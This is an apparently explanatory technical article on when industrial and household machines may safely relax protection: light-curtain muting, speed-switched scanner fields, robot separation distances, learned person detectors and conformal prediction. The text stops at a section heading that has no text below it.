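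The standard also requires a status signal or indicator. In Siemens' design, the controller monitors the indicator lamp's wiring and ends muting if a wire breaks. Rockwell Automation's *Two-sensor Symmetrical Muting (TSSM)* describes a similar rule that keeps the curtain active whenever the lamp is defective or missing.

In practice, the limit on total muting time is much looser than the 4 seconds suggest. The load in the example needs 7.5 seconds of muting, but ABB's software accepts a limit of up to 120 minutes. Datalogic's *Functions* lists settings from 10 to 1,080 minutes, as well as an option for no limit. An 18-hour limit gives no practical protection, so the limit is useful only if the designer matches it to the load.

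### When a sensor sticks

If dirt permanently blocks sensor 1, it signals a load while sensor 2 does not. When the two disagree for longer than the permitted interval, Siemens' program registers a fault and shuts down the conveyor and the machine, so the fault is detected before the next load arrives. If sensor 1 instead fails in the clear state, the next load blocks sensor 2 first, which is the wrong order, and the machine stops. Either failure interrupts production but leaves people protected.

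Both sensors in a pair may also stick. If both are already on and neither has just switched, ABB's software reports an error and does not mute the curtain. After any such fault, somebody must clear the cause and press a reset button before a restart. Dietrich and colleagues require the button to be outside the hazardous area, in a place where the person pressing it can see the whole area.

According to ABB, muting sensors do not have to be fail-safe. They can be ordinary proximity switches or light barriers, because the safety controller combines and checks their signals. The muting system as a whole still has to reach the required performance level.

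### How a person can get in with the goods

The sensors establish that something long is moving through the opening in the right order. They do not establish that nobody is with it. Dietrich and colleagues therefore allow muting only if something else keeps people safe in the meantime, and usually that is the load, which blocks the opening. This depends on how well the load fits:

- **In front or behind.** In the example, the curtain is muted but empty for 0.75 seconds before the load and again after it. The load is never more than 150 mm away during those moments, which leaves too little room for a person.
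- **Alongside.** The standard limits the gap beside the load to 200 mm, according to von Pfeil (2026), in *Muting in practice*. He adds that real gaps are often much wider, for example when a pallet is only partly loaded. Von Pfeil works for Leuze, which sells alternatives to conventional muting.
- **On the pallet.** Designers should mount the sensors high enough to detect the goods and miss the pallet. Otherwise a person riding on an empty pallet would mute the curtain.

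Some plants deliberately break the last rule because goods in mesh containers do not give the sensors a steady signal. They let the pallet trigger muting instead. Von Pfeil warns that anyone can then disable the curtain by placing an empty pallet in the opening.

### Accidents with bypassed guards and cleared beams

WorkSafe Queensland's *Worker killed in conveyor crush* describes the prosecution of a company that had authorised its workers to bypass a malfunctioning light curtain. The workers had to feed material by hand between the rollers of a large machine during daily start-up. The rollers drew in one worker's hands, causing crushing and multiple amputations, and the company was fined $20,000 in 2017. Muting rules would have forbidden the bypass, because nothing else protected the workers' hands while the curtain was off.

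At a fertiliser factory in Western Australia, a machine operator accidentally triggered a light sensor, and the arm of a robot palletiser (a robot that stacks goods on pallets) moved and crushed him against steel rollers. WorkSafe WA's *Worker fatally injured by a robot palletiser* (2013) reports that the fence had a gap through which people could squeeze without activating any safety device. A single signal that a person could trigger was enough to move the arm. The rule that muting needs two independent signals in a set order guards against the same kind of mistake.

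Unblocking a light beam can set a machine moving while a worker is in its path. OSHA's *Employee injured when palletizer actuates unexpectedly* describes a 1987 case in which a worker entered a sugar-bag palletizer to clear a jam. He moved a bag that had apparently been blocking a light-beam safety device, and the machine started and crushed him. CDC's *Worker Dies After Being Crushed By A Soft Drink Palletizer Lift* (1996) describes a similar death. SafetyNow's *Automated palletizer crushes worker*, which seems to retell that case, says the worker climbed under the lift and removed a ball of cellophane that was blocking the beam, and the lift dropped on him.

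In these palletizer accidents, the beam was clear even though a worker was inside the machine, outside the beam's path. A light curtain across an opening has the same limitation, since it detects people crossing it but not people already inside. The reset button therefore needs to be where the person pressing it can see the whole hazardous area.

### A scanner field that shrinks with speed

Driverless forklifts relax protection in a different way. A laser scanner at the front monitors a protective field on the floor ahead, and the vehicle brakes if anything enters it. The field has to be at least as long as the stopping distance

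d = v·t + v² / (2a),

where v is the speed, t the delay before braking begins and a the deceleration. With a delay of 0.4 s and a deceleration of 1 m/s², a vehicle needs 2.8 m to stop from 2 m/s but only about 0.33 m from 0.5 m/s. A fixed field of 2.8 m would keep the vehicle from creeping up to a loading bay. Engineers therefore store several fields and let the measured speed select one, which they call field switching.

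SICK's *Safe AGV Forklift* (2017), the manual for one such system, sets out nine combinations of direction, steering and speed. The vehicle's manufacturer has to draw each field and set the speed ranges in advance.

| Movement | Speed ranges | Protective fields |
|---|---|---|
| Standstill or very slow | One | The smallest front field and the smallest rear field |
| Forward, straight | Slow, medium, fast | Three front fields, one for each range |
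| Forward, turning right | Slow, fast | Two fields for right-hand curves |
| Forward, turning left | Slow, fast | Two fields for left-hand curves |
| Backward | Fast | A second rear field |

An encoder on the driven axle measures speed and direction. If it reported too low a speed, the scanner would use too short a field, so the system has to detect encoder faults. This forklift has one encoder, whose two output voltages follow the sine and cosine of the shaft's angle. Because sin²θ + cos²θ = 1 at every angle, the controller can detect many faults by checking the voltages against each other. SICK's manual forbids disabling this check. A vehicle with two encoders could compare their readings instead. If they disagreed by more than a set tolerance, the controller could not tell which was right, so the safe response would be to stop the vehicle.

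The forklift has separate sources for its steering angle. Two safety switches detect which way the wheel points, and the vehicle's main controller separately reports left and right turns. The vehicle stops if these signals are inconsistent or if any sensor loses power or its connection to the safety controller. A turn signal that lasts longer than 120 seconds causes an error. The whole system is rated PL d.

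Enlarging the field can be riskier than shrinking it because, as the vehicle speeds up, the larger field may already contain a person who is too close for the vehicle to stop in time. SICK therefore warns manufacturers to switch fields before the danger arises. Some scanners also report an error if a switching command arrives out of order, including models described in Keyence's *Safety Laser Scanners* that store up to 32 pairs of protective and warning fields.

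Once the field is clear, the forklift waits two seconds and drives on without a manual reset. Automatic restart is safer here than at a light curtain because the scanner monitors the floor where the forklift is about to go.

ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, assigns a performance level to each safety function, according to TÜV Rheinland (2021). The current version allows higher speeds in "restricted zones". Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, notes that this requires a detailed hazard assessment and additional protective measures. As with the stored fields, people decide beforehand where the looser limit is acceptable.

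### What makes the permission certifiable

To certify muting or field switching, an engineer has to put an upper limit on how often it weakens protection at the wrong moment. With a few pre-approved modes, the engineer can check each mode and each transition between them. Nine combinations of speed and field shape are few enough to test, but a model that could choose any speed and any shape would create far too many.

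The signals also need to be independent and their faults detectable. Suppose each of two sensors falsely reports a load through a fault that occurs at a rate λ, and each fault lasts for a time τ before the system finds it. If the faults are independent, both sensors are wrong together at a rate of about

2λ²τ.

With λ at one fault in 10,000 hours and a check every minute, the joint failure rate is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, far below the PL d ceiling of 10⁻⁶. If a fault can stay hidden for a month, the rate rises to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about 15 times the ceiling. Frequent checks do not help if the sensors fail together. If one fault in 20 affects both, the joint rate is at least 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, however often the system compares them.

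Protection must return when a signal is lost, so that a broken wire or power failure only stops production. A timeout limits how long a mistaken permission can last if every other check fails to detect it.

Even a permission that meets all these conditions would be unsafe without a physical reason to accept the looser mode. In the examples above, the pallet blocks the opening, and the slow forklift can stop within its shorter field. Someone has to establish that the approved situation is safe, because reliable signals only confirm that the system is in it.

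### A trained classifier as one of the signals

A classifier trained to recognise the expected goods on camera could easily supply an extra condition for muting. ABB's software has a separate input through which the ordinary process controller enables muting, and Dietrich and colleagues suggest a similar check that identifies goods by bar code or radio tag. The classifier could only tighten the safety limits, because the four sensors would still have to agree if it wrongly approved a load, and the conveyor would stop if it wrongly rejected one.

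Letting the classifier replace one of the required signals is harder to justify. Individual muting sensors do not have to be fail-safe, so the classifier might not need its own PL d rating. But the remaining signals would have to distinguish people from goods when the classifier failed to.

Leuze's smart process gating mutes a light curtain without muting sensors. The process controller sends one signal shortly before the goods arrive, and the goods supply the second by breaking the curtain within four seconds. If a classifier supplied the first signal and mistook a person for a load, the person would supply the second by walking into the beams. The second signal would therefore not be an independent check on whether a person was there. In Leuze's version, the first signal comes from the conveyor's control, and the timing leaves less than 200 mm between the goods and the curtain.

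Classifier errors are also harder to detect than a stuck switch. A controller can detect a dead camera or a frozen image, but a wrong classification with a high confidence score looks the same as a correct one. Comparing the outputs of two models won't reveal an error they share, and they may make the same mistake if they use the same camera or similar training data.

One certified scanner listed by DirectIndustry, an online equipment catalogue, has a PFH_D of 9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Showing with 95% confidence that a classifier's dangerous errors are equally rare would take about 33 million hours of testing without such an error. This comparison somewhat favours the scanner, because PFH_D covers faults in the device but not failures to detect objects it was never designed to detect. But the catalogue also states which objects the scanner can detect, down to surfaces that reflect only 1.8% of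 the light, whereas a trained person detector's limits can't be described by a single reflectivity figure.

Standards allow for classification. BSI's listing of the specification *Safety of machinery safety related sensors used for the protection of persons* includes distinguishing people from other objects in its scope. It notes that sensors in public places may also have to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands. To join the certified layer, a classifier would need an assessment of the whole sensor, not just of the classifier's average accuracy.

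### Safety devices that already tell people from goods

Some safety light curtains already distinguish people from goods without a trained neural network. Dietrich and colleagues describe a curtain that is mounted horizontally beside the conveyor and evaluates each beam separately. It measures the sizes and spacing of the parts of a load carrier and checks that they move through the field in a consistent pattern. An object that is too long, moves at the wrong speed or enters from the wrong place triggers a stop. The curtain can relearn the dimensions for each new carrier, but only within programmed limits on the width and number of objects, and it never switches off completely.

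This method needs more space. The minimum distance between a safeguard and the hazard is

S = K·T + C,

where K is a person's approach speed, T the machine's stopping time and C an allowance for how far someone can reach before detection. Using 1,600 mm/s and 0.5 s, Dietrich and colleagues calculate 1,650 mm for a muted curtain with widely spaced beams and 1,880 mm for a horizontal one. They consider pattern recognition the safest way to separate people from goods, and say that it can reach the highest safety level. It may still miss somebody who rides on the load or walks beside it.

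Leuze's other alternative uses two laser scanners to form a vertical protective field across the opening. Sensors measure the position and width of the goods, and the system opens a matching gap in the field. The rest of the field stays active, so it can detect a person walking alongside the goods, and a wrong measurement opens only part of the field. According to von Pfeil, this arrangement allows PL d.

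These methods transfer poorly to a home. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2018), the current standard for applying such devices, covers people aged 14 and older around industrial machines, so it does not cover a toddler in a kitchen. Muting is also safe in a factory because the pallet that the sensors detect blocks the opening, whereas nothing stops someone from walking through the door into an empty kitchen.

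## Faster motion when no person is detected

A household robot that speeds up in an empty kitchen has to slow down in time when its owner walks back in. Speed and separation monitoring expresses this requirement as a minimum distance between people and the moving arm.

### How far away a person has to be

ISO/TS 15066 builds the minimum distance from six terms. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, write it as

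S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the speed the specification assumes at most distances when no sensor measures the person's speed. The arm moves towards the person at 1.0 m/s. It starts to brake after a reaction time of 0.1 s and then takes 0.3 s to stop at constant deceleration.

| Term | What it covers | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
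| S_h | The person's travel until the arm has stopped | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m |
| S_r | The arm's travel before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | The arm's travel while it brakes | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m |
| C | How far a hand can reach into the monitored space before the sensor detects it | Depends on the sensor |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | Depends on the sensor |
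| Z_r | Error in the robot's own position | Depends on the robot |

The motion terms add up to 0.89 m, and the person's walking makes up almost three-quarters of that. Clara Vu, who co-founded the sensor company Veo Robotics, stresses in Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety* that the distance has to include how far people can move while the robot is stopping. Because the person and arm approach each other at 2.6 m/s, every extra tenth of a second of sensing delay adds 0.26 m to the distance.

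The total also includes margins for reach and measurement error. For sensors that monitor a flat field, the reach term is C = 8(d − 14), where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the sensor reliably detects. A sensor that detects objects down to 30 mm adds 128 mm. Adding 150 mm for error in the person's measured position and 10 mm for error in the robot's brings the total to about 1.18 m.

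If the reaction time and the deceleration stay the same, the distance without margins at an arm speed of v metres per second is

0.16 + 0.58v + 0.15v² metres.

This gives 0.31 m at 250 mm/s and 1.37 m at 1.5 m/s, so a fast arm needs much of an ordinary kitchen to be clear of people.

Factories often apply the principle more coarsely, using fixed zones or a yes-or-no check for people, according to *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Faroni, Spanò et al., 2025). In the paper's simulated cell, the robot stopped when a person was within 1.2 m and sped up again in steps of a quarter of full speed, reaching full speed when the person was more than 2.4 m away. A neural network learned to predict these slowdowns so that planners could estimate how long a job would take. The network did not control the robot's speed, so its errors could disrupt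 a schedule but not injure anyone.

### Three grounds for treating a space as empty

The formula only helps if the robot can tell where people are. It can conclude that a space has nobody in it from three different kinds of evidence. A depth sensor may measure the space as empty because it receives light back from the wall behind it. A classifier may label the object there as a chair or a cart. Or a person detector may detect no one in the image.

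Suppose a toddler is playing under a blanket on the kitchen floor. The depth sensor registers a lump, so the space does not count as empty and the robot stays slow. A classifier may well label the lump as laundry, and a person detector may detect no one, just as it would on a bare floor.

Only the depth measurement is positive evidence that the space is empty. A "not a person" label depends on the classifier being right about that object. "No person recognised" depends on the camera seeing everywhere a person could be, and on the detector recognising every person in view.

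### FreeMove counts unexplained space as occupied

Veo Robotics' FreeMove system relies on measurements showing that space is empty. Up to eight sensors around a robot cell emit infrared light and time its return to calculate a distance for every pixel. Dark fabric may reflect too little light, and a simple program might treat the missing signal as empty space. Vu argues that this is inadequate because a body part may be present without showing up in the data.

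FreeMove therefore sorts space into empty, occupied and unknown. A volume counts as empty only if the sensors detect something behind it. If they detect nothing in it or behind it, it is unknown, and the software treats it as occupied. The same rule covers volumes that the robot or a workpiece hides from every sensor, since someone could be reaching into one.

FreeMove also distinguishes between "what could be a human and what definitely isn't", according to *Announcing Safety-Certified Veo FreeMove®* by the company's founders, Sobalvarro, Vu and Denenberg. They contrast this with machine learning and claim that their method can be shown to fall back on safe conclusions in ambiguous situations. The software treats an object as a possible person until it can rule that out, so an unfamiliar object slows the robot.

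According to a case study by Intel, which supplied some of the chips, two processors calculate distance redundantly. Each sensor also has two imagers that view the same scene, so the system can compare their images pixel by pixel. The testing company TÜV Rheinland certified FreeMove to PL d, category 3, in April 2021. A certified system can therefore raise a robot's speed automatically when a space is empty.

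There is little evidence of how much time this saves. Intel's case study describes a saving of 19 seconds per item when assembling car suspension parts, but that scenario compares a robot lifting heavy parts with a worker lifting them, so it does not isolate the benefit of letting the robot move faster.

Symbotic, a maker of warehouse robots, bought substantially all of Veo's assets in a deal that closed on 19 July 2024, and said it would integrate FreeMove into its own warehouse system (Symbotic, 2024). Veo had raised $57 million but sold for $8.7 million, according to *Symbotic acquires Veo Robotics for $8.7M* (Crowe, 2024), and its founders joined Symbotic. Neither account links the sale to a safety problem, but the price suggests that passing certification did not make the product a commercial success.

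### Recognising body parts to save time

Bricher and Müller tested a robot arm that moved faster when no person was recognised, the riskier basis for allowing more speed. A neural network located a person or individual body parts in a camera's colour image, and the system looked up their distance in the matching depth image. If a detected body part came too close, the arm slowed to a speed at which contact would stay within the force and pressure limits for that part. For their screwing tool, this speed was 50 mm/s near the head and lower legs, 100 mm/s near the hands and chest, and 200 mm/s near the thighs.

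Otherwise the arm could move at up to 1.6 m/s. If the network missed a head, the arm might move at 32 times the permitted speed, with about 1,000 times the permitted kinetic energy.

The experiment compared four kinds of network on a real robot that tightened three screws on an engine block while a worker did other jobs nearby. It also tested a laser scanner, which slowed the arm when it detected anything in its field, and an arm that always moved at the lowest speed.

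| Method | Longest delay | Person's travel in that time | Largest position error on any axis | Average cycle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the person | 370 ms | 0.59 m | 0.77 m | 24.8 s |
| Outline of the person | 559 ms | 0.89 m | 0.42 m | 25.6 s |
| Positions of joints | 305 ms | 0.49 m | 0.21 m | 22.8 s |
| Outline of each body part | 812 ms | 1.30 m | 0.15 m | 22.8 s |
| Laser scanner | – | – | – | 27.0 s |
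| Always slow | – | – | – | 35.1 s |

The best network cut the cycle time by 12.3 seconds (35%) compared with the arm that always moved slowly, and by about 16% compared with the scanner. But the scanner alone saved 8.1 seconds, two-thirds as much, even though it is a conventional safety sensor that can't tell a person from a trolley.

The remaining third is probably an overestimate, because the framework's minimum distances look too short. Bricher and Müller leave out the arm's braking distance, reasoning that the robot slows down instead of stopping. They allow 5 mm for the arm's travel before braking, which is the distance it covers in the 3 ms needed to query its joint angles. But the arm can keep moving while the network processes an image. It could cover up to 0.49 m at full speed towards the person during the shortest of the four delays.

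They also set the reach term to zero because one camera pixel covers less than 14 mm at a distance of 4 m. However, a pixel that small does not guarantee that the network will recognise a hand. A reach term above zero would increase the required distance between the person and the robot, so the arm would slow earlier and save less time.

Detection errors varied widely with the method and the pose. The network that drew a box around the person gave no usable result in 7% of samples, both when the subject walked past at 5.5 m and when the subject lifted boxes at 3.5 m. The whole-body outline network had no failures in any of 13 conditions, each with about 1,000 samples. All of these samples showed the same person, so they are weak evidence of how the network would perform with somebody smaller, older or differently dressed.

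Bricher and Müller describe their work as a feasibility study, not a certified or deployable safety system. They list the single subject, single task and small number of repetitions as limitations.

*Monitoring RAS operation*, guidance by Wang, Wang and colleagues on camera-based monitoring of collaborative robots, gives an example that discards any detection with a confidence below 80%. This threshold removes many false alarms, but it would also exclude a crouching worker detected with 79% confidence from the safety calculation. FreeMove would instead treat the uncertain space as occupied. Wang and colleagues expect later video frames to make up for a missed detection, and they warn against using the method as a robot's only safety system.

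### Telling people from vehicles

The Fraunhofer institutes IKS and IGCV in Germany are developing a prototype that lets a robot arm move faster mainly when it detects that a nearby object is not a person. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a factory cell that both workers and driverless vehicles enter. A conventional scanner slows the robot for either. PROTECT uses a camera and a trained model to tell them apart, so the arm keeps its full speed when a vehicle passes. The arm also runs at full speed when a person is in the outermost of three zones, but it slows down when they enter the middle zone and stops when they enter the one nearest the arm.

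The project adds conventional motion detection, which needs no training data and can detect people whose protective clothing the model doesn't recognise. This improves on a person detector alone because the two methods have different weaknesses. Both could still miss a worker who stands motionless in unfamiliar clothing.

Vehicles also set off the motion alarm, so some part of the system presumably has to cancel it when one drives in. If the trained model can cancel it, motion detection is not independent of the model, and it no longer protects a worker whom the model mistakes for a vehicle or one who is walking close behind a vehicle.

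Fraunhofer IKS gives no error rates or cycle times, so readers cannot weigh the benefit against the risk. Researchers from the two institutes discussed the prototype with machine builders and certification bodies at the end of 2025, and Fraunhofer IKS still calls the safety of AI components an open issue.

### What Nvidia and Fort Robotics offer

Larger companies made similar promises in 2026. On 22 June, NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, a safety system. One part connects robots to cameras mounted around a warehouse. According to eWeek's *Nvidia’s New ‘Halos’ System Aims to Make Robots Safer Around Humans*, robots can then detect hazards around blind corners and adjust their speed. Futurum Group's *How NVIDIA is Building a Critical Safety Layer for Physical AI* adds that the design addresses cases where a robot's onboard safety sensors limit its efficiency.

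FORT Robotics joined the programme the same day. In *FORT Extends Trust Layer by adding Outside-In Safety with NVIDIA Halos* (2026), the company promises to use external sensors to control robots dynamically "at maximum efficiency". External cameras reduce the hidden space around a robot, which would help any of the methods above. But a robot can become more efficient either because the system has measured more space as empty or because a model has recognised nobody, and the safety case is very different for each.

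The certificates these companies hold cover parts of the system other than the person detector. Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* reports that the testing company TÜV SÜD has certified the Halos Core software under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the robot computer, the Halos operating system and the link to the sensors for "certification readiness". A certified computer can run a person detector reliably, but the certificate does not limit how often the detector misses somebody.

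Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit, is building Nvidia's platform into its human-detection system. Nvidia's inspection programme will evaluate Agility's software and computers against standards that include ISO 13849, according to Humanoid Guide's *NVIDIA Halos safety platform adds Agility Digit as first adopter*. The programme prepares companies for certification by outside bodies and does not replace it.

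FORT Robotics (2023) announced that its Endpoint Controller had been certified at safety integrity level 3, a stricter grade than PL d. The controller sends and receives safety commands over Wi-Fi or Ethernet, so the certificate is evidence that it delivers commands such as "stop" reliably. A certified link would deliver a wrong "all clear" from a faulty detector just as reliably.

Some certified products from 2026 measure distance instead of recognising people. Sensory Robotics (2026) introduced a system, certified by the American testing company UL, that uses time-of-flight sensors and lets an industrial robot run at full speed when the area around it is clear. Mantis Robotics sells an arm with range-based object detection and says all its safety features are certified to PL d (*Mantis Robotics achieves safety certification for fenceless, high-speed industrial robot*, Robotics 24/7). Both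 descriptions come from the manufacturers. For humanoids, a research project at the German university RPTU still lists real-time human detection at PL d among its goals.

### The price of a false absence

Suppose the household robot moves at 0.25 m/s when somebody may be near and at 1.5 m/s when the model's output is "empty". The speed is six times higher, so the kinetic energy is 36 times higher. If a collision involves 5 kg of the arm, the energy rises from 0.16 J to 5.6 J.

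How much harm this adds depends on what the robot is holding and how it makes contact. Going by Haddadin and colleagues' results on blunt impacts, a padded arm might only bruise an adult at this speed. The same mistake is far more serious if the robot is holding a bread knife or traps someone's hand.

The number of false absences depends on the household as well as the detector. Suppose that somebody is within range 5% of the time, that the detector misses 1% of these cases, and that it correctly outputs "empty" in 99% of the others. The share of "empty" outputs that are false is then

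q = (0.05 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.00053,

or about 1 in 1,900. If the same detector works in a busy family kitchen where somebody is nearby half the time, 1 in 100 of its "empty" outputs is false. A manufacturer that tests the robot in quiet homes would therefore get a misleading figure for crowded ones.

The break-even rule from the bread example, q < g / (g + H), can also be written as

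H / g < (1 − q) / q,

where g is the gain from one correct relaxation and H the extra harm to expect from one false one. In the quiet kitchen, relaxing pays only if H is less than about 1,900 times g. If a correct relaxation saves one minute and the owner values an hour at $20, g is 33 cents and H has to stay below about $630. An injury that costs $100,000 and follows one false absence in a hundred already makes H $1,000. In the busy kitchen, H would have to stay below $33.

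The rule adds up gains and losses even when they fall on different people. The owner saves the minute, but a visiting child may be injured. Safety standards avoid this trade by limiting the rate of dangerous failures, no matter how useful the machine is.

If a person approaches the robot twice an hour and every missed detection leads to harm, a detector that misses each approach with probability p will lead to harm 2p times an hour on average. To stay below the PL d ceiling of 10⁻⁶ per hour, p must be below 5 × 10⁻⁷. A 1% miss rate would lead to harm once every 50 hours on average, which is 20,000 times the permitted rate.

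In a real kitchen, most missed detections would injure nobody. But designers already account for how often people are exposed when they choose the required performance level, so excluding harmless misses from the miss rate would count exposure twice and overstate the protection.

Confirming with 95% confidence that p is below the limit would take about six million approaches without a miss, or nearly two years of continuous testing at one approach every ten seconds.

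### Repeated frames share the same mistake

An obvious reply is that a camera takes many pictures of each approach. At 30 frames a second, a person who walks 2 m at 1.6 m/s appears in about 37 of them. If the detector missed 7% of frames independently, it would miss six in a row with probability

0.07⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷,

which is already below the required 5 × 10⁻⁷. Six frames take only a fifth of a second.

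Successive frames are not independent, however, because they show the same person in nearly the same pose, clothes and light, and the same model processes them all. If a dark coat against a dark cupboard defeats the model in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. Suppose a fraction c of approaches have a cause that lasts from start to finish, and the detector misses a fraction m of frames at random in the rest. The probability of missing all n frames is

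c + (1 − c)mⁿ.

More frames reduce the second term but not c. If only one approach in 10,000 has a lasting cause of missed detections, the detector's miss probability can't fall below 10⁻⁴, which is 200 times too high.

Failures clustered this way in Bricher and Müller's results. When the subject stood 2.5 m from the camera, the joint-position network failed to locate the right upper arm in 31% of samples but the left in 1%. When the subject sat 5.5 m away with outstretched arms, the body-part outline network failed on the left lower arm in 41% of samples and never on the right. An average over all poses and limbs would hide both of these high failure rates.

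Adding a different kind of sensor helps more than adding frames. A thermal camera may detect a person whose dark coat makes them hard to detect with a colour camera, and radar may be unaffected by a heat source that interferes with the thermal camera. Engineers would still have to measure how often the sensors fail together, because some obstacles, such as a closed cupboard door, block both cameras. Calibrated prediction sets, the subject of the next section, can attach an error rate to a model's output, but correlated frames complicate that method too.

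### Children, people on the floor and hidden corners

The factory assumptions fit a home badly. A child running at 3 m/s covers 1.2 m in the 0.4 s the arm needs to react and stop, which would raise the distance in the first example from 0.89 m to 1.45 m. Small children also spend time under tables and behind open cupboard doors, where a camera on the robot may show only one of their feet.

People lying down are particularly hard to recognize. Bricher and Müller's subject stood, sat, walked, gestured and lifted boxes but never lay on the floor. An older person who has fallen may be partly hidden and in a pose that is rare in the training images. If the person is also still, motion detection will not help, and the model might output "no person" for as long as they lie there.

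FreeMove's rule would handle these cases safely but would often keep the robot slow. Suppose the nearest hidden space is behind the counter and the margins are 0.29 m, as calculated above. The formula allows about 1 m/s if that space is 1.2 m from the arm, 0.5 m/s at 0.8 m, and only the original 250 mm/s at 0.6 m. If the space is closer than 0.6 m, the robot would have to rely on its contact limits, as it does now.

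Depth sensors on the ceiling would let the robot see more of the room and move faster, but they cost money and many people would dislike having them in their kitchens. Clutter is a harder problem, because a strict rule counts every chair and shopping bag as a possible person, so the robot may rarely reach full speed. Intel's case study mentions a "backgrounding" step for FreeMove after each change of layout, presumably to record what belongs in the cell. A factory can repeat this step every few weeks, but a home would need it several times a day because families move their chairs that often.

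A manufacturer would therefore be tempted to let a trained model remove the chairs and bags from the list of possible people. This would loosen the safety limit, because the arm would then be allowed to move fast near an object that the depth sensor has correctly detected. The safety of the toddler under the blanket would again depend entirely on the model's label.

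## Conformal prediction around a moving person

A manufacturer needs to know how often a model is wrong before letting it relax a safety limit, and the model's own confidence score is a poor guide. Conformal prediction instead measures any model's errors on real examples and uses them to turn its output into a set of possible answers. This set contains the truth with a chosen probability, provided that new data resemble the examples.

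Researchers at Stanford and three other universities have used conformal prediction to let a robot arm work closer to a person than a standard motion model would allow. In their paper, *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) also estimate how often the arm would hit someone as a result, expressed as a PFH_D.

### From past errors to a prediction set

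Suppose a model predicts where a person's hand will be in 0.4 seconds, and engineers want a region that contains the hand 95% of the time. To build it with split conformal prediction, the usual version of conformal prediction, they need a calibration set of examples that the model did not see in training.

1. They choose a score that is high when a prediction is bad, such as the distance between the predicted and the actual position.
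2. They run the model on the calibration set, say 99 recorded movements, and calculate the score for each.
3. They sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉. Here n is the number of calibration examples, ε is the permitted error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and ε = 0.05, k is 95. Suppose the 95th smallest error is 12 cm.
4. For each new movement, they draw a sphere with a 12 cm radius around the predicted position. This sphere is the prediction set.

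*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. If the new movement is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This guarantee holds however bad the model is, but a worse model produces a larger sphere.

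High coverage needs a lot of data. For 99.99% coverage, ε is 0.0001, so n must be at least 9,999 to keep k from exceeding n. With exactly 9,999 examples, the threshold is the largest error among them. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the threshold is infinite with fewer examples. The prediction set then covers the whole room. The detector in the previous section had to miss fewer than one approach in two million, which would take at least 1,999,999 calibration examples.

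Even 9,999 examples give 99.99% coverage only on average over many possible calibration sets. A manufacturer has just one set, which may give higher or lower coverage. If the scores are independent and continuous, there is a 37% chance that coverage is below 99.99%. To be 99% sure of reaching the target, the manufacturer would need about 46,000 examples and would still have to use the largest error as the threshold.

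### An early robot that asked for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies conformal prediction to a robot's choice of action. In one kitchen example, a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. The paper's system, KnowNo, has a language model list four possible actions, adds "an option not listed here", and has the model score all five. A threshold calibrated on 400 labelled examples removes the unlikely options. The robot then carries out the option that is left, or asks a person to choose if there are several.

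On a real mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, KnowNo reached the right plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. Without help, the same model planned correctly in 62%. But the robot completed only 76% of the tasks with KnowNo, because the guarantee covers only the choice of plan. It assumes that the robot has perceived the objects correctly, that it can carry out the action, and that people answer its questions correctly.

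KnowNo has the basic design of a conformal gate, a rule that lets the robot act alone only when the prediction set is small enough. However, it does not change any certified limit, and a 15% error rate is far too high for a safety function.

### From cameras to a stop

Thumm and colleagues' system predicts where a person's body will be and checks that the arm can stop before reaching it. It works in five steps:

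1. A neural network locates 13 body joints in the images from two cameras and estimates the uncertainty of each position.
2. Triangulation combines the two views into three-dimensional positions, each with its own uncertainty.
3. A second network takes the last 50 poses, which cover two seconds, and predicts the next ten, which cover 0.4 seconds.
4. Conformal calibration draws a sphere around each predicted joint position.
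5. A safety controller called SARA shield checks the arm's planned movement against the spheres.

The score in step 4 is the prediction error divided by σ, the network's estimate of its own uncertainty in the least certain direction. The radius of a sphere is then

r = α × σ,

where α is the calibrated threshold. Suppose α for the wrist is 8. If the wrist is in plain view and σ is 2 cm, the sphere has a radius of 16 cm. If the wrist is half hidden and σ is 6 cm, the radius grows to 48 cm. Each of the 13 joints has its own threshold for each of the ten future instants, which makes 130 thresholds.

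SARA shield joins the spheres of neighbouring joints into capsules and adds a margin for the thickness of the body. Between predicted instants, it enlarges the spheres at 2 m/s. Every 4 milliseconds in the simulations, it checked the next small step of the arm's intended movement, followed by a braking movement to a complete stop. If no part of the arm could touch any capsule before the stop, the arm took the step. Otherwise, the arm followed the last movement that had passed the check, which also ended in a stop. An arm that starts at rest therefore always has a checked way of stopping.

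The arm must still be able to stop before contact, but the model determines how much space this rule protects. Thumm and colleagues compare it with a motion model based on ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards. The ISO-based model assumes that any part of the body may move at up to 2 m/s in any direction, which adds 80 cm to the radius around each joint over 0.4 seconds, even if the person is standing still. The learned system replaces this worst case with a forecast, so in the terms of the first section it relaxes the separation limit.

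### How much closer the arm may come

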